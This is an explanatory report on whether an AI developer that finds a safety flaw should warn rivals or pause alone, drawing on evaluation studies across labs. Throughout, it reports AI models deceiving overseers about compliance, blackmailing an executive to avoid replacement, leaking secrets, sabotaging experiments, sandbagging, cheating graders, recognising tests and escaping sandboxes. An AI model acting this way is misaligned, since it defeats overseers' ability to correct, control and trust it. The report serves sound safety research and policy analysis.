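# Sharing safety findings with rival AI developers instead of pausing alone

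## The choice facing a developer that finds a flaw its rivals may share

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and they build them in much the same way, so when one of these frontier developers finds a flaw, its rivals' models may have it too. Evidence that a model, its safeguards or its training process can cause or allow serious harm is called a safety finding. A developer with such a finding can halt training or release while its rivals continue (a unilateral pause). It can also tell rivals, a government or the public what it found (disclosure). Since 2025, whether disclosure can replace a pause has become a practical question for AI companies.

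In a hypothetical but realistic case, a developer is a few weeks from releasing a new model that does well on most tests. But in some tests, when the model can't finish a task without breaking a rule, it breaks the rule and then reports to its overseers that it complied. The company's researchers suspect the cause is a training method that rewards the model for satisfying an automated grader. Rivals use the same method, but nobody at the company has seen inside a rival's training process, so the company can only suspect that their models have the same flaw.

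### Where such a flaw could come from

Developers first train a model to predict text and then improve it by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task many times, a grader (a program or another AI model) scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. A model can therefore learn to do what its grader rewards instead of what its designers want. This difference is hard to see while the grader has access to the model's behavior and scores it accurately.

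*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure how far a model follows its grader's preferences over those of its developer's leadership. The researchers, from OpenAI and the outside evaluator Apollo Research, took copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at successive stages of one RL run, before any safety training. They trained two versions of each copy on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite; in the other set, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then measured the difference in how often the two versions used the style. This gap grew from the early copies to the late ones. As a check, they also tested a model that others had deliberately trained to cheat its grader. Its gap was 86 points, compared with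 33 for the unmodified version.

Coding style is harmless, but the same pattern appeared in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task required. Beliefs about what the grader rewarded had far more effect on whether the late copy kept its promise than on whether the early copy did. The copies had no safety training, so these results don't measure how often the o3 that OpenAI released deceives. They do make it reasonable for the developer to suspect that its rivals share the flaw, because, as the researchers point out, every frontier lab is scaling up RL. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a separate Anthropic experiment that also supports this suspicion. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks began to fake compliance with safety rules, though nobody had trained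 it to do so.

In an evaluation, such as the test with the promise, researchers put a model in a set situation and record what it does. Some evaluations measure capability, or what a model can do, and others measure propensity, or what it tends to do. Safeguards are measures that prevent or catch harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filters that screen its answers, and monitors that watch it work. Outsiders usually reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. A rival with API access might reproduce the deception, but it would not see the graders or the training run, and so would not see the cause.

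As of December 2026, the main American frontier developers are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (Grok), formerly xAI. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are among the leading Chinese developers. Outside groups also check developers' work. METR and Apollo Research study models for dangerous capabilities and propensities, and Redwood Research reviews companies' safety claims. The US government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the UK government does so through its AI Security Institute.

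### What the developer can do

The developer has six broad options, and it can combine most of them.

| Option | What it costs | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the flaw quietly | Engineering time, perhaps a late release | The developer's own users, if the fix works |
| Warn rivals privately | Some secrets and some lead; legal risk | Users of the rivals that act on the warning |
| Tell a government | Control over what happens next | Potentially users of every developer the government can reach |
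| Publish | Reputation; attackers can read it too | Users of any developer that acts, small ones included |
| Pause alone | Revenue and position in the race | People whom the developer's own model would have harmed |
| Offer to pause if others do | Little until others accept, then as much as a pause | Nobody until others accept, then potentially everyone |

Fixing the flaw quietly is the easiest option, and the results can look very good. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before they acted. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognized the tests. Højmark and colleagues raise the same worry about fixes of this kind, since training against misbehavior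 may only teach a model which behavior its grader rewards. A developer that keeps the flaw and the fix to itself has no outsider to check whether the training removed the deception or hid it.

A private warning at least alerts other researchers to the problem. The large developers can send one through the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* arrangement, which members signed in March 2025. But recipients don't have to act on the warning, and developers outside the arrangement don't receive it.

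Governments can test several companies' unreleased models, which rivals can't easily do for each other. By May 2026, according to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new testing agreements that month, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But officials may go further than the developer wanted, or act out of public view. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The news pushed the Trump administration into what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls an unprecedented role as gatekeeper. By August smaller companies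 were complaining that they couldn't read the rules, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

Publishing a finding reaches everyone, but a company that publishes fast may get the diagnosis wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It took that back after a longer investigation found that the models had tended to explain away good evidence that the systems were real. It concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.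 A rival that read only the first notice would have checked its network settings but not its models' behavior.

Critics may also question a developer's motives when it warns of risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company's talk of risk gets it accused of hype and of seeking regulation that suits it. When Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI might soon build its own successors, Scientific American summed up the reception in the headline *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

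Companies sometimes pause on their own. OpenAI paused its model training in July 2026, according to its chief executive Sam Altman, after its agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. An offer to pause if others do has so far been harder to act on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but it also lists what is missing: a way to check that others have stopped, an agreed trigger, a condition for starting again, and someone to judge disputes. Checking is hard because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Without these arrangements, a developer can make the offer in good faith and still release its model the same week.

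### The argument against pausing alone

The argument for carrying on is that if the developer holds its model back, people will use a rival's model with the same flaw, so the public will be no safer. The developer would also lose money, influence and access to the most advanced models, which it needs for safety research, and the lead would pass to a developer that cares less about safety. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risk, similarly argues that if one developer stopped while others went on without strong protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and more careful ones could no longer do safety research. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, but it dropped that commitment for this reason in the February 2026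 rewrite. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* cites a remark in Time by the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies cited the same competitive pressure when they asked the US government to back a coordinated slowdown.

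The strength of the argument depends on numbers that the developer mostly doesn't have. Suppose nine in ten of the people who would have used the new model switch to rivals. If the rivals' models deceive their overseers equally often, the pause still removes a tenth of the harm. If they do so 50% more often, the harm rises by about a third. If they don't have the flaw, the pause removes all of the harm. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that everyone has this problem, which is a guess in the opening case. Anthropic also notes in its policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer stops and less careful ones overtake it, has not yet happened.

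The policy makes an exception if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model able to automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay for as long as it needs to make a strong safety case, or until its lead is gone. This exception makes sense because users would have no comparable rival to switch to.

The basic reply is that a developer is still responsible for harm done by its own model, even if a rival's would have done the same harm. Anthropic accepts much of this. It promises to admit when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, however little they add to the risk from rivals' models. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust that oversees the company must explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic also keeps the right to pause in cases its commitments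 don't cover and promises to "strongly consider" doing so, but it won't bind itself in advance.

Restraint may also change what rivals do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few such conversations, Amodei writes, the other companies almost always took more interest in the practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* announcement says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. In September 2026, Anthropic unilaterally committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would follow.

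These are real cases of one company's example spreading, though the first two rest on Anthropic's own account. The steps involved, such as writing a framework or issuing badges to evaluators, all cost far less than holding back a finished model, and a rival gains much more by ignoring a pause than by ignoring a framework. Nobody has good evidence on what a long, public and costly halt by a leading developer would do. *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm* is a piece of fiction about such a halt, and its author argued in a comment that the shock alone would have a huge impact. That seems plausible for governments and the press, but it's less clear for competitors, who would suddenly have new customers to win.

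### Four kinds of finding

How a developer should respond depends as much on what it found as on what its rivals will do. A weakness in safeguards, a bad propensity, a dangerous capability, and an error in training or monitoring each need a different response.

Weaknesses in safeguards are the flaws most like ordinary software vulnerabilities. The typical example is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anyone who learns the details can use them, so publishing them before rivals have a fix puts the rivals' users at risk. But a developer can often repair its filters without retraining the model, and a rival can test in an afternoon whether the same input works on its own model.

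A finding about a bad propensity describes how often a model misbehaves in a particular situation, and the propensity can be hard to detect in other situations. When Anthropic rebuilt one of its cybersecurity incidents as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The company's audits before release had not revealed misbehavior that serious, because none of them combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. A rival would need to know the situation in some detail to check for the same tendency. That description would be less useful to attackers than a jailbreak.

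A dangerous capability may involve no malfunction. Claude Mythos found security flaws because it was good at the task, and a rival's next model may find them too as its abilities improve. The developer has no defect in the model to patch, but it can restrict who uses the model and strengthen the safeguards around it. The people who most need a warning may be those who maintain the vulnerable software. Telling competitors about the capability also reveals what is achievable, which may speed up their development.

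The clearest known case of a shared flaw is an error in training. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read this "chain of thought" (CoT) for signs of bad intent. If a grader also reads it and rewards what looks good, the model may learn to write reassuring reasoning, which would make the monitors useless. Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning hidden from graders. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic failed to do this more than once while training several Claude models. OpenAI then found that some of its own graders had seen the reasoning of recent models too. It concluded that the damage was not detectable, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed. Warning rivals about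 such a mistake is embarrassing, but it gives attackers almost no help, and the rivals can check their own training records without running new tests on a model.

The developer in the opening case has found a bad propensity. The suspected cause, a training method, is harder to classify because it is doing what every lab adopted it to do. The developer can measure the deception in its own model, and can change or turn off the method to see whether the deception goes away. It can't do either for its rivals' models without their help, and can only observe how the released ones behave.

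## Finding out whether rivals' models have the same flaw

The developer in the opening case suspects that rivals' models also break rules and then report that they complied. One clear failure in a rival's model is enough to show that the flaw exists elsewhere, but the developer also has to find out how often the model fails this way and whether the cause is the same. The argument against pausing alone depends mostly on the failure rate, which takes hundreds of runs to estimate. Finding the cause usually takes the rival's help.

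### Why flaws recur, and why they may not

Frontier models have similar architectures, learn from much of the same text and go through similar kinds of RL, so a flaw in one may have a cause that the others share. The best evidence for a common cause concerns RL. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined copies of o3 from a stretch of RL that aimed only at capability. It looked for "metagaming", its term for reasoning about how someone outside a task might grade or monitor it. The training included no tests of honesty or obedience, yet when OpenAI ran such tests, the share of runs in which o3 wrote that it was probably in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming also increased on hard engineering tasks. OpenAI saw the same increase in later training runs. OpenAI suggests that heavy RL on a capable enough model may tend to produce metagaming, because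 thinking about the grader helps to earn reward on many kinds of task. All these runs were OpenAI's, so this is a prediction for other companies' models.

Training data could also spread a flaw. Developers collect much of their text from the same public sources, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that a small share of contaminated training data can make a model dishonest in other areas. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, is a more direct route. If the stronger model's outputs include false reports of compliance, the weaker model is trained on them.

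Models can also pick up bad behavior from each other after training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check, with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat copied it. The cheating carried over to a new problem with no teammates' submissions to look at, where the rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. So a rival's model that cheats in a shared workspace may have learned the cheat there. To find out how training affected the model, a developer should test it with a clean record.

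Two companies could use the same RL method and still release very different models, because safety training comes later and changes a lot. Between the last RL copy and the o3 that OpenAI released, the rate of falsifying logs in one test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another test, where the model learned that a high score would block its release, the rate of deliberately doing badly rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (Apollo Research, 2025) compared an early copy of Claude Opus 4 with the released version. The released model schemed about half as often when the prompt gave it an ordinary goal or none, but there was no significant difference when the prompt told it to pursue its goal above everything else. If one company's safety training can reduce a failure in one situation and leave or worsen it in another, a second company's training could easily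 do the reverse.

Safeguards outside the model make the comparison harder still. A rival may filter out harmful answers before the user sees them, so a tester who uses the API measures the model and the filter together and can't tell whether the model itself has the flaw. The filter may protect the public well enough, but it's less reassuring if the rival's own staff run the model without it.

### Evidence that failures exist across developers

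Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study of June 2025 is the best-known test of whether one company's finding applies to other companies' models. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model was instructed to promote American interests. It then learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that day with a model that had the opposite goal. To make honest options seem unavailable, the researchers wrote emails showing that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the board was out of reach. They ran the scenario 100 times per model.

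Fifteen of the 16 models blackmailed the executive at least some of the time. The exception, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, did so in 12% of runs after a small addition to the prompt. In a second scenario, where a supposed competitor asked for confidential blueprints, every model leaked them in some runs. In control versions with no threat to the model and no conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was one by Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers argued, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2025), that the consistency across providers suggests "this is not a quirk of any particular company's approach". It is fair to conclude that the behavior exists in other companies' models, though the scenarios were artificial and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

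OpenAI and Apollo Research tested for something closer to the deception in the opening case. They looked for covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. OpenAI reports that they found such behavior in its own o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Its announcement gives rates only for o3 and o4-mini, so it doesn't show which company had the worst problem.

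Nearly all models seem to cheat on hacking tests. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to break the rules of its cybersecurity tasks. The institute treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases. In *Every Model Cheats*, published the same month, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, and all but one cheated under the ordinary instructions. The models had cheated on 37.1% of the tasks they appeared to solve.

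The evidence on jailbreaks goes back further. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that attacks they had developed on small open models also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude, though much less often on Claude. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models from nine providers in 904 scenarios for *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) and found weak resistance to attack in every model family. In a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan in November 2026, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. These rates don't show whether the same attacks work on several models, since two models with a rate of 3% might be vulnerable to the same few attacks or to completely different ones.

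### What a clean result is worth

A failure in a rival's model proves that the flaw is there, but a run of clean results is much weaker evidence that the flaw is absent. Developers can easily overestimate how much clean results prove.

Suppose the developer runs its test 300 times on a rival's released model, assuming the terms of use allow it, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p, which is about 0.0099, or roughly 1%. So the rival's model could still fail once in every hundred tasks. If customers put it in the same situation 100,000 times a month, that would be 1,000 false reports. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a good approximation of the bound, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

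Published comparisons often use few runs per model. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran a scenario 20 times on each of 12 models, in which an AI research agent disagreed with an experiment and could secretly sabotage it. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs, Kimi K2.6 in one, and the other ten models in none. A model with no sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 14%. Pooling the ten models' 200 runs lowers that bound to 1.5%, but only for their average rate. One of them could still have a rate of 14% if the other nine never sabotaged the experiment. The researchers warn that 20 runs can show that a behavior recurs but can't rank the models.

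The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and represent the situations the developer cares about. Repeating a single scenario 300 times doesn't meet this condition. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that writes test scenarios for a behavior, plays them out with a model and scores the results. When the tool ran each of 50 scenarios five times, some consistently produced the behavior and others consistently didn't. More repeats of those scenarios would reveal almost nothing new, so the developer would learn more from running 300 different scenarios once each.

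Suppose the developer's own model fails in 18 of 300 runs of the same test, or 6%. The 95% interval is roughly 4% to 9%, well above the rival's upper bound of 1%. Taken at face value, this result would badly weaken the case against a pause, though it wouldn't show that the rival's model is free of the flaw.

### How much the rates differ

The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table shows the cheating rates beside results from three other comparisons. The comparisons measure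 different behaviors, so only the spread within each row is meaningful.

| Comparison | What it counts | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Blackmail, with a threat of replacement and a conflict over goals | About 0% (Llama 4 Maverick) | 96% (Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Petrova and Burden, 2026 | Scenarios the model did not pass | 10.0% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) | 57.2% (Mistral Large 3) |
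| Lynch and colleagues, 2026 | Covert sabotage of an experiment | 0 of 20 runs (ten models) | 11 of 20 runs (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Gray Swan, 2026 | Cheating on ordinary tasks | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

Some of the largest differences are between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of Gray Swan's runs, far less often than the company's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, although the uncertainty is large (the interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%). When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each company had one of the two models that did best on OpenAI's scheming tests. A developer therefore needs to ask about a particular model, rather than about a company's models in general, and ask again when the rival releases the next one.

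How often a model fails in one way is only a rough guide to how often it fails in another. Petrova and Burden found that models that behave well in one respect tend to behave well in others, except in self-preservation. But Alibaba's Qwen3-235B blackmailed in 9% of Anthropic's runs and leaked the blueprints in 76%. In Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, Google's newest models were among the most resistant. A good general score is a reason to expect a lower rate of a particular flaw, but it can't replace a test for that flaw.

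When models fail in the same way but at very different rates, some developer has probably found something that reduces the failure. A gap as wide as 0.8% to 62.8% would be hard to explain by capability alone, and AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. AISI thinks training details, including safety training, account for much of the difference. If so, a developer with a high rate has good reason to ask one with a low rate what it did.

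But the rate may also be low because the model recognized the test, or because its developer trained it against that kind of test without changing much else. On Anthropic's blackmail scenario, for example, Lynch and colleagues say that the company has since made substantial progress, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed in 0% of runs. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognizing a test, the rate rose to about 7%. That is still far below Claude Opus 4's 96% in the original study, so much of the improvement may be real, but the 0% score overstated it.

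### How a test can favor one model

Anthropic repeatedly revised the prompts for its blackmail scenario to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave, and then ran them on other companies' models. It didn't similarly search for scenarios in which other companies' models would misbehave but Claude wouldn't. A test made this way tends to exaggerate the flaw in the developer's own model relative to its rivals'. The developer in the opening case would have the same problem, because it found its test by looking for flaws in its own model.

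If a rival's model fails a test that the developer tuned on its own model, that is strong evidence that the rival's model has the flaw too. A pass is weaker evidence that the flaw is absent, because the test's wording may be wrong for that model, as Anthropic's was for Llama 4 Maverick.

Lynch and colleagues tested AI judges, which are models that label the behavior of other models. They showed the judges transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction, and told them that a truthful label would help train such refusals out of future models. Five Claude judges gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of calls, compared with 1% to 14% for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. The flaw may be peculiar to Claude, but the researchers say the low rates don't show that other companies' models would label truthfully in general. The transcripts concerned AI welfare and surveillance,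 which Claude models often treat as morally important, and the researchers hadn't looked as hard for subjects that might sway the other models.

Their result also suggests caution about which model scores the transcripts. Developers often use an AI model for this, and their own is the natural choice. Gupta and colleagues compared 11 possible judges with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but they had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying mistakes made by that model and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used Opus 4.1 to judge their main results, which cover 16 models and four behaviors, including self-preservation and sabotage on instruction. For each model and behavior, they ran three sets of 100 conversations and counted those that scored at least 7 out of 10. The choice of model to play the user also affects the scores. When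 they tried to bring out a trait they had deliberately given a model, using GPT-5 as the user raised the score by about one point, while using other models raised it by about six.

Test recognition is harder to correct. In a variant of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs that it called real and in 6.5% of those that it called a test. Suppose two models both behave exactly like this but differ in how easily they recognize a test. A model that takes four runs in five to be real would show a blackmail rate of 45%. A model that takes only one in five to be real would show 16%. Their behavior in real use could be identical, but a comparison would suggest that one is almost three times as dangerous. (The example assumes that what a model writes about its situation reflects what drives its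 actions, which Anthropic says it can't be sure of.)

OpenAI and Apollo tested this influence more directly by editing the models' reasoning. The models took covert actions less often when the researchers inserted thoughts about being in a test, and more often when the researchers removed such thoughts. But in the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the most even though it also wrote most often that it might be in a test, in 12 of 20 runs. The developer therefore can't assume that a more suspicious model is worse than its test results suggest.

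A developer could try to adjust for test recognition by reading what each model wrote before it acted. But it often has the full reasoning only for its own model, not its rival's. Even AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 required access to the model's internal workings, which an API normally doesn't give. If a developer adjusts its own model's rate upward for test recognition but not its rival's, for lack of data, the rival's model will look better than it should.

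The developer can avoid some of this by settling on its scenarios before it sees any rival's results, searching as hard for failures in a rival's model as it did in its own, and using judges from more than one company. Lynch and colleagues want fixed, shared versions of such tests that favor no developer. Gray Swan's tracker partly meets this goal by running the models it tracks through the same scenarios and keeping the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

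### Whether the cause is the same

Two models can fail a test at the same rate for different reasons, so matching rates don't show that they have the same flaw. In Anthropic's main blackmail scenario, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta both blackmailed in 80% of runs. When Anthropic removed the conflict over goals and kept only the threat of replacement, Grok's rate fell to 51% and GPT-4.1's fell to about zero. GPT-4.1 seems to have needed a goal to defend, while the threat alone was often enough for Grok.

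Changing one condition at a time is probably the best an outsider can do, and it requires only more runs. Instructions are an obvious one to vary. Kouremetis tried telling the models not to cheat, first briefly and then with a list of banned behaviors and a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure. The average rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but for four models the instructions increased cheating in some cases. So a fix that helps one company's model could make another's worse, even when both have the same symptom.

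The form of the misbehavior can be another clue. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI ran each model 475 times, and GPT-5.5 tried to cheat in 11.4% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. With samples of that size, the difference could easily be chance. But The Decoder notes that the GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet for answers, while the Claude models got around the limits of their test environment. Both behaviors could come from the same learned habit of doing whatever earns the score, or they could come from different gaps in training, in which case closing one gap would not close the other.

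It also helps to compare failures scenario by scenario, because overall failure rates don't show whether models fail in the same places. If two models each fail in 10% of scenarios for unrelated reasons, they should both fail in about 1%, but if they have the same flaw, the overlap could approach 10%. A high overlap isn't proof, because almost any model would fail in some scenarios, but a low one gives good reason to doubt a common cause. Gray Swan publishes its results by model and by environment, so others can roughly compare where the models cheat.

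Asking a rival's model why it misbehaved isn't enough to establish whether it has the same flaw. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often hadn't mentioned it in their reasoning. OpenAI had much better access to o3 and still couldn't tell from the model's reasoning why it took some of the harmful actions.

If the developer in the opening case turns off the suspect training method and its model stops deceiving, the developer has found a cause worth telling rivals about. Each rival can then run the same experiment on its own model.

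## Deciding whether a warning can replace a pause

A pause protects people from the developer's own model, while a warning protects them from rivals' models if those models have the same flaw and the rivals fix it. The developer in the opening case has to compare the two while knowing little about its rivals' models or how the rivals will react. A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows which unknowns matter most.

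### A worked example

Suppose the developer's model accounts for 30% of all use and its rivals' models for 70%. Every model has the flaw, which causes 1 unit of harm a month across all use. The developer needs three months to fix its own model, and the calculation covers six months.

If the developer fixes the flaw quietly and keeps its model on the market, its users suffer 0.3 units of harm a month for three months, or 0.9 units. Its rivals' users suffer 0.7 units a month for six months, or 4.2 units, for a total of 5.1. Suppose the developer instead withdraws its model until the fix is ready, and 80% of its users move to a rival's model while the rest do without AI for those three months. The users who move suffer 0.72 units, so the total falls only to 4.92.

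Suppose the developer keeps its model on the market but warns its rivals, who then have a 50% chance of fixing the flaw by the end of month three. The expected harm to the rivals' users falls to 3.15 units, and total expected harm falls to 4.05. If the developer both pauses and warns, the total is 3.87.

| Choice | Harm to the developer's usual users | Harm to rivals' usual users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
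| Fix quietly | 0.9 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Pause alone | 0.72 | 4.2 | 4.92 |
| Warn without pausing | 0.9 | 3.15 | 4.05 |
| Pause and warn | 0.72 | 3.15 | 3.87 |

The pause saves 0.18 units, while a warning saves 2.1 if rivals act on it, so the warning is better if the chance that they act exceeds about 9%. Pausing as well would save another 0.18 units, so the warning can replace the pause unless that extra saving justifies three months off the market. The pause also saves more if rivals act quickly. If they all fixed the flaw within a month, users who switched would face it for only that month, and the pause would save 0.66 units.

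### When the result reverses

These figures assume that rivals' models do as much harm per user as the developer's. Let r be rivals' harm per user divided by the developer's, so that r = 1 in the example. A pause prevents 0.9 × (1 − 0.8r) units of harm, and a warning prevents 2.1 × q × r, where q is the chance that rivals act on it. If rivals don't have the flaw, r is 0, so the warning prevents no harm and the pause prevents 0.9 units because everyone who switches gets a safer model. If r is above 1.25, the pause does more harm than good.

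A developer that has tested its rivals' models can put the results into the formula. If harm is proportional to the earlier failure rates, 6% for its own model and at most 1% for its rivals', a pause would save at least 0.78 units, while a warning would save at most 0.35 even if every rival acted on it. If the developer has no test results, it can set r to its confidence that rivals share the flaw. With a 50% chance that rivals act on the warning, a warning saves more than a pause only if the developer is at least 51% confident.

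The share of customers who switch matters too. The developer in the opening case hasn't released its new model, so its customers can keep using the old one. If the old model doesn't have the flaw and only 30% of customers switch, a delay saves 0.63 units. A warning would need a 30% chance of success to match that.

If nobody knows how to fix the flaw, the pause has no end date. Harm over the six months would reach 6 units, and pausing for the whole period would prevent only 0.36 units. A warning can't include a fix, but it lets more researchers look for one. If that gave a 50% chance of a fix for everyone by month three, it would prevent 1.5 units on average. Until then, rivals could protect their users only by restricting their own models, which they are much less likely to do than apply a fix.

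Switching to a rival's model doesn't matter when the harm arises inside the developer. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers a model that uses its access to an organization's systems to tamper with them, for example by altering the results of safety research. No rival's model would do that damage in its place, so the developer can prevent all of it by taking the model out of internal use. Delaying only the release would not help, because staff would still be using the model. A warning might help rivals avoid the same problem, but it would not protect the developer.

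Waiting is riskier when the harm would be a single irreversible event, such as losing control of a model. If the harm is steady, the developer can warn its rivals, watch what they do and pause later if they do nothing. It can't rely on pausing later if the first serious failure could be the catastrophe. If one unfixed model would be enough to cause the event, a warning works only if every rival acts on it. With four rivals that each have an independent 50% chance of acting, the chance that all four do is about 6%. Pausing alone wouldn't help much in that case either, because the rivals' models would still be in use. It helps most when only the developer's model could cause the event, because the pause then removes the whole risk for as long as the developer's lead lasts.

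### Whether a warning speeds rivals up

A warning can do harm if rivals learn from it what is possible. If that led them to release a dangerous capability one month earlier, it would add 0.7 units in the worked example, two-thirds of what the warning saves.

Information about rivals can raise risk even when it doesn't help anyone build anything. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e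 is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is low, a team can easily make up for low capability by choosing less safety.

Each team chooses the safety level that suits it best given what the others do. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity and maximum capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
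|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
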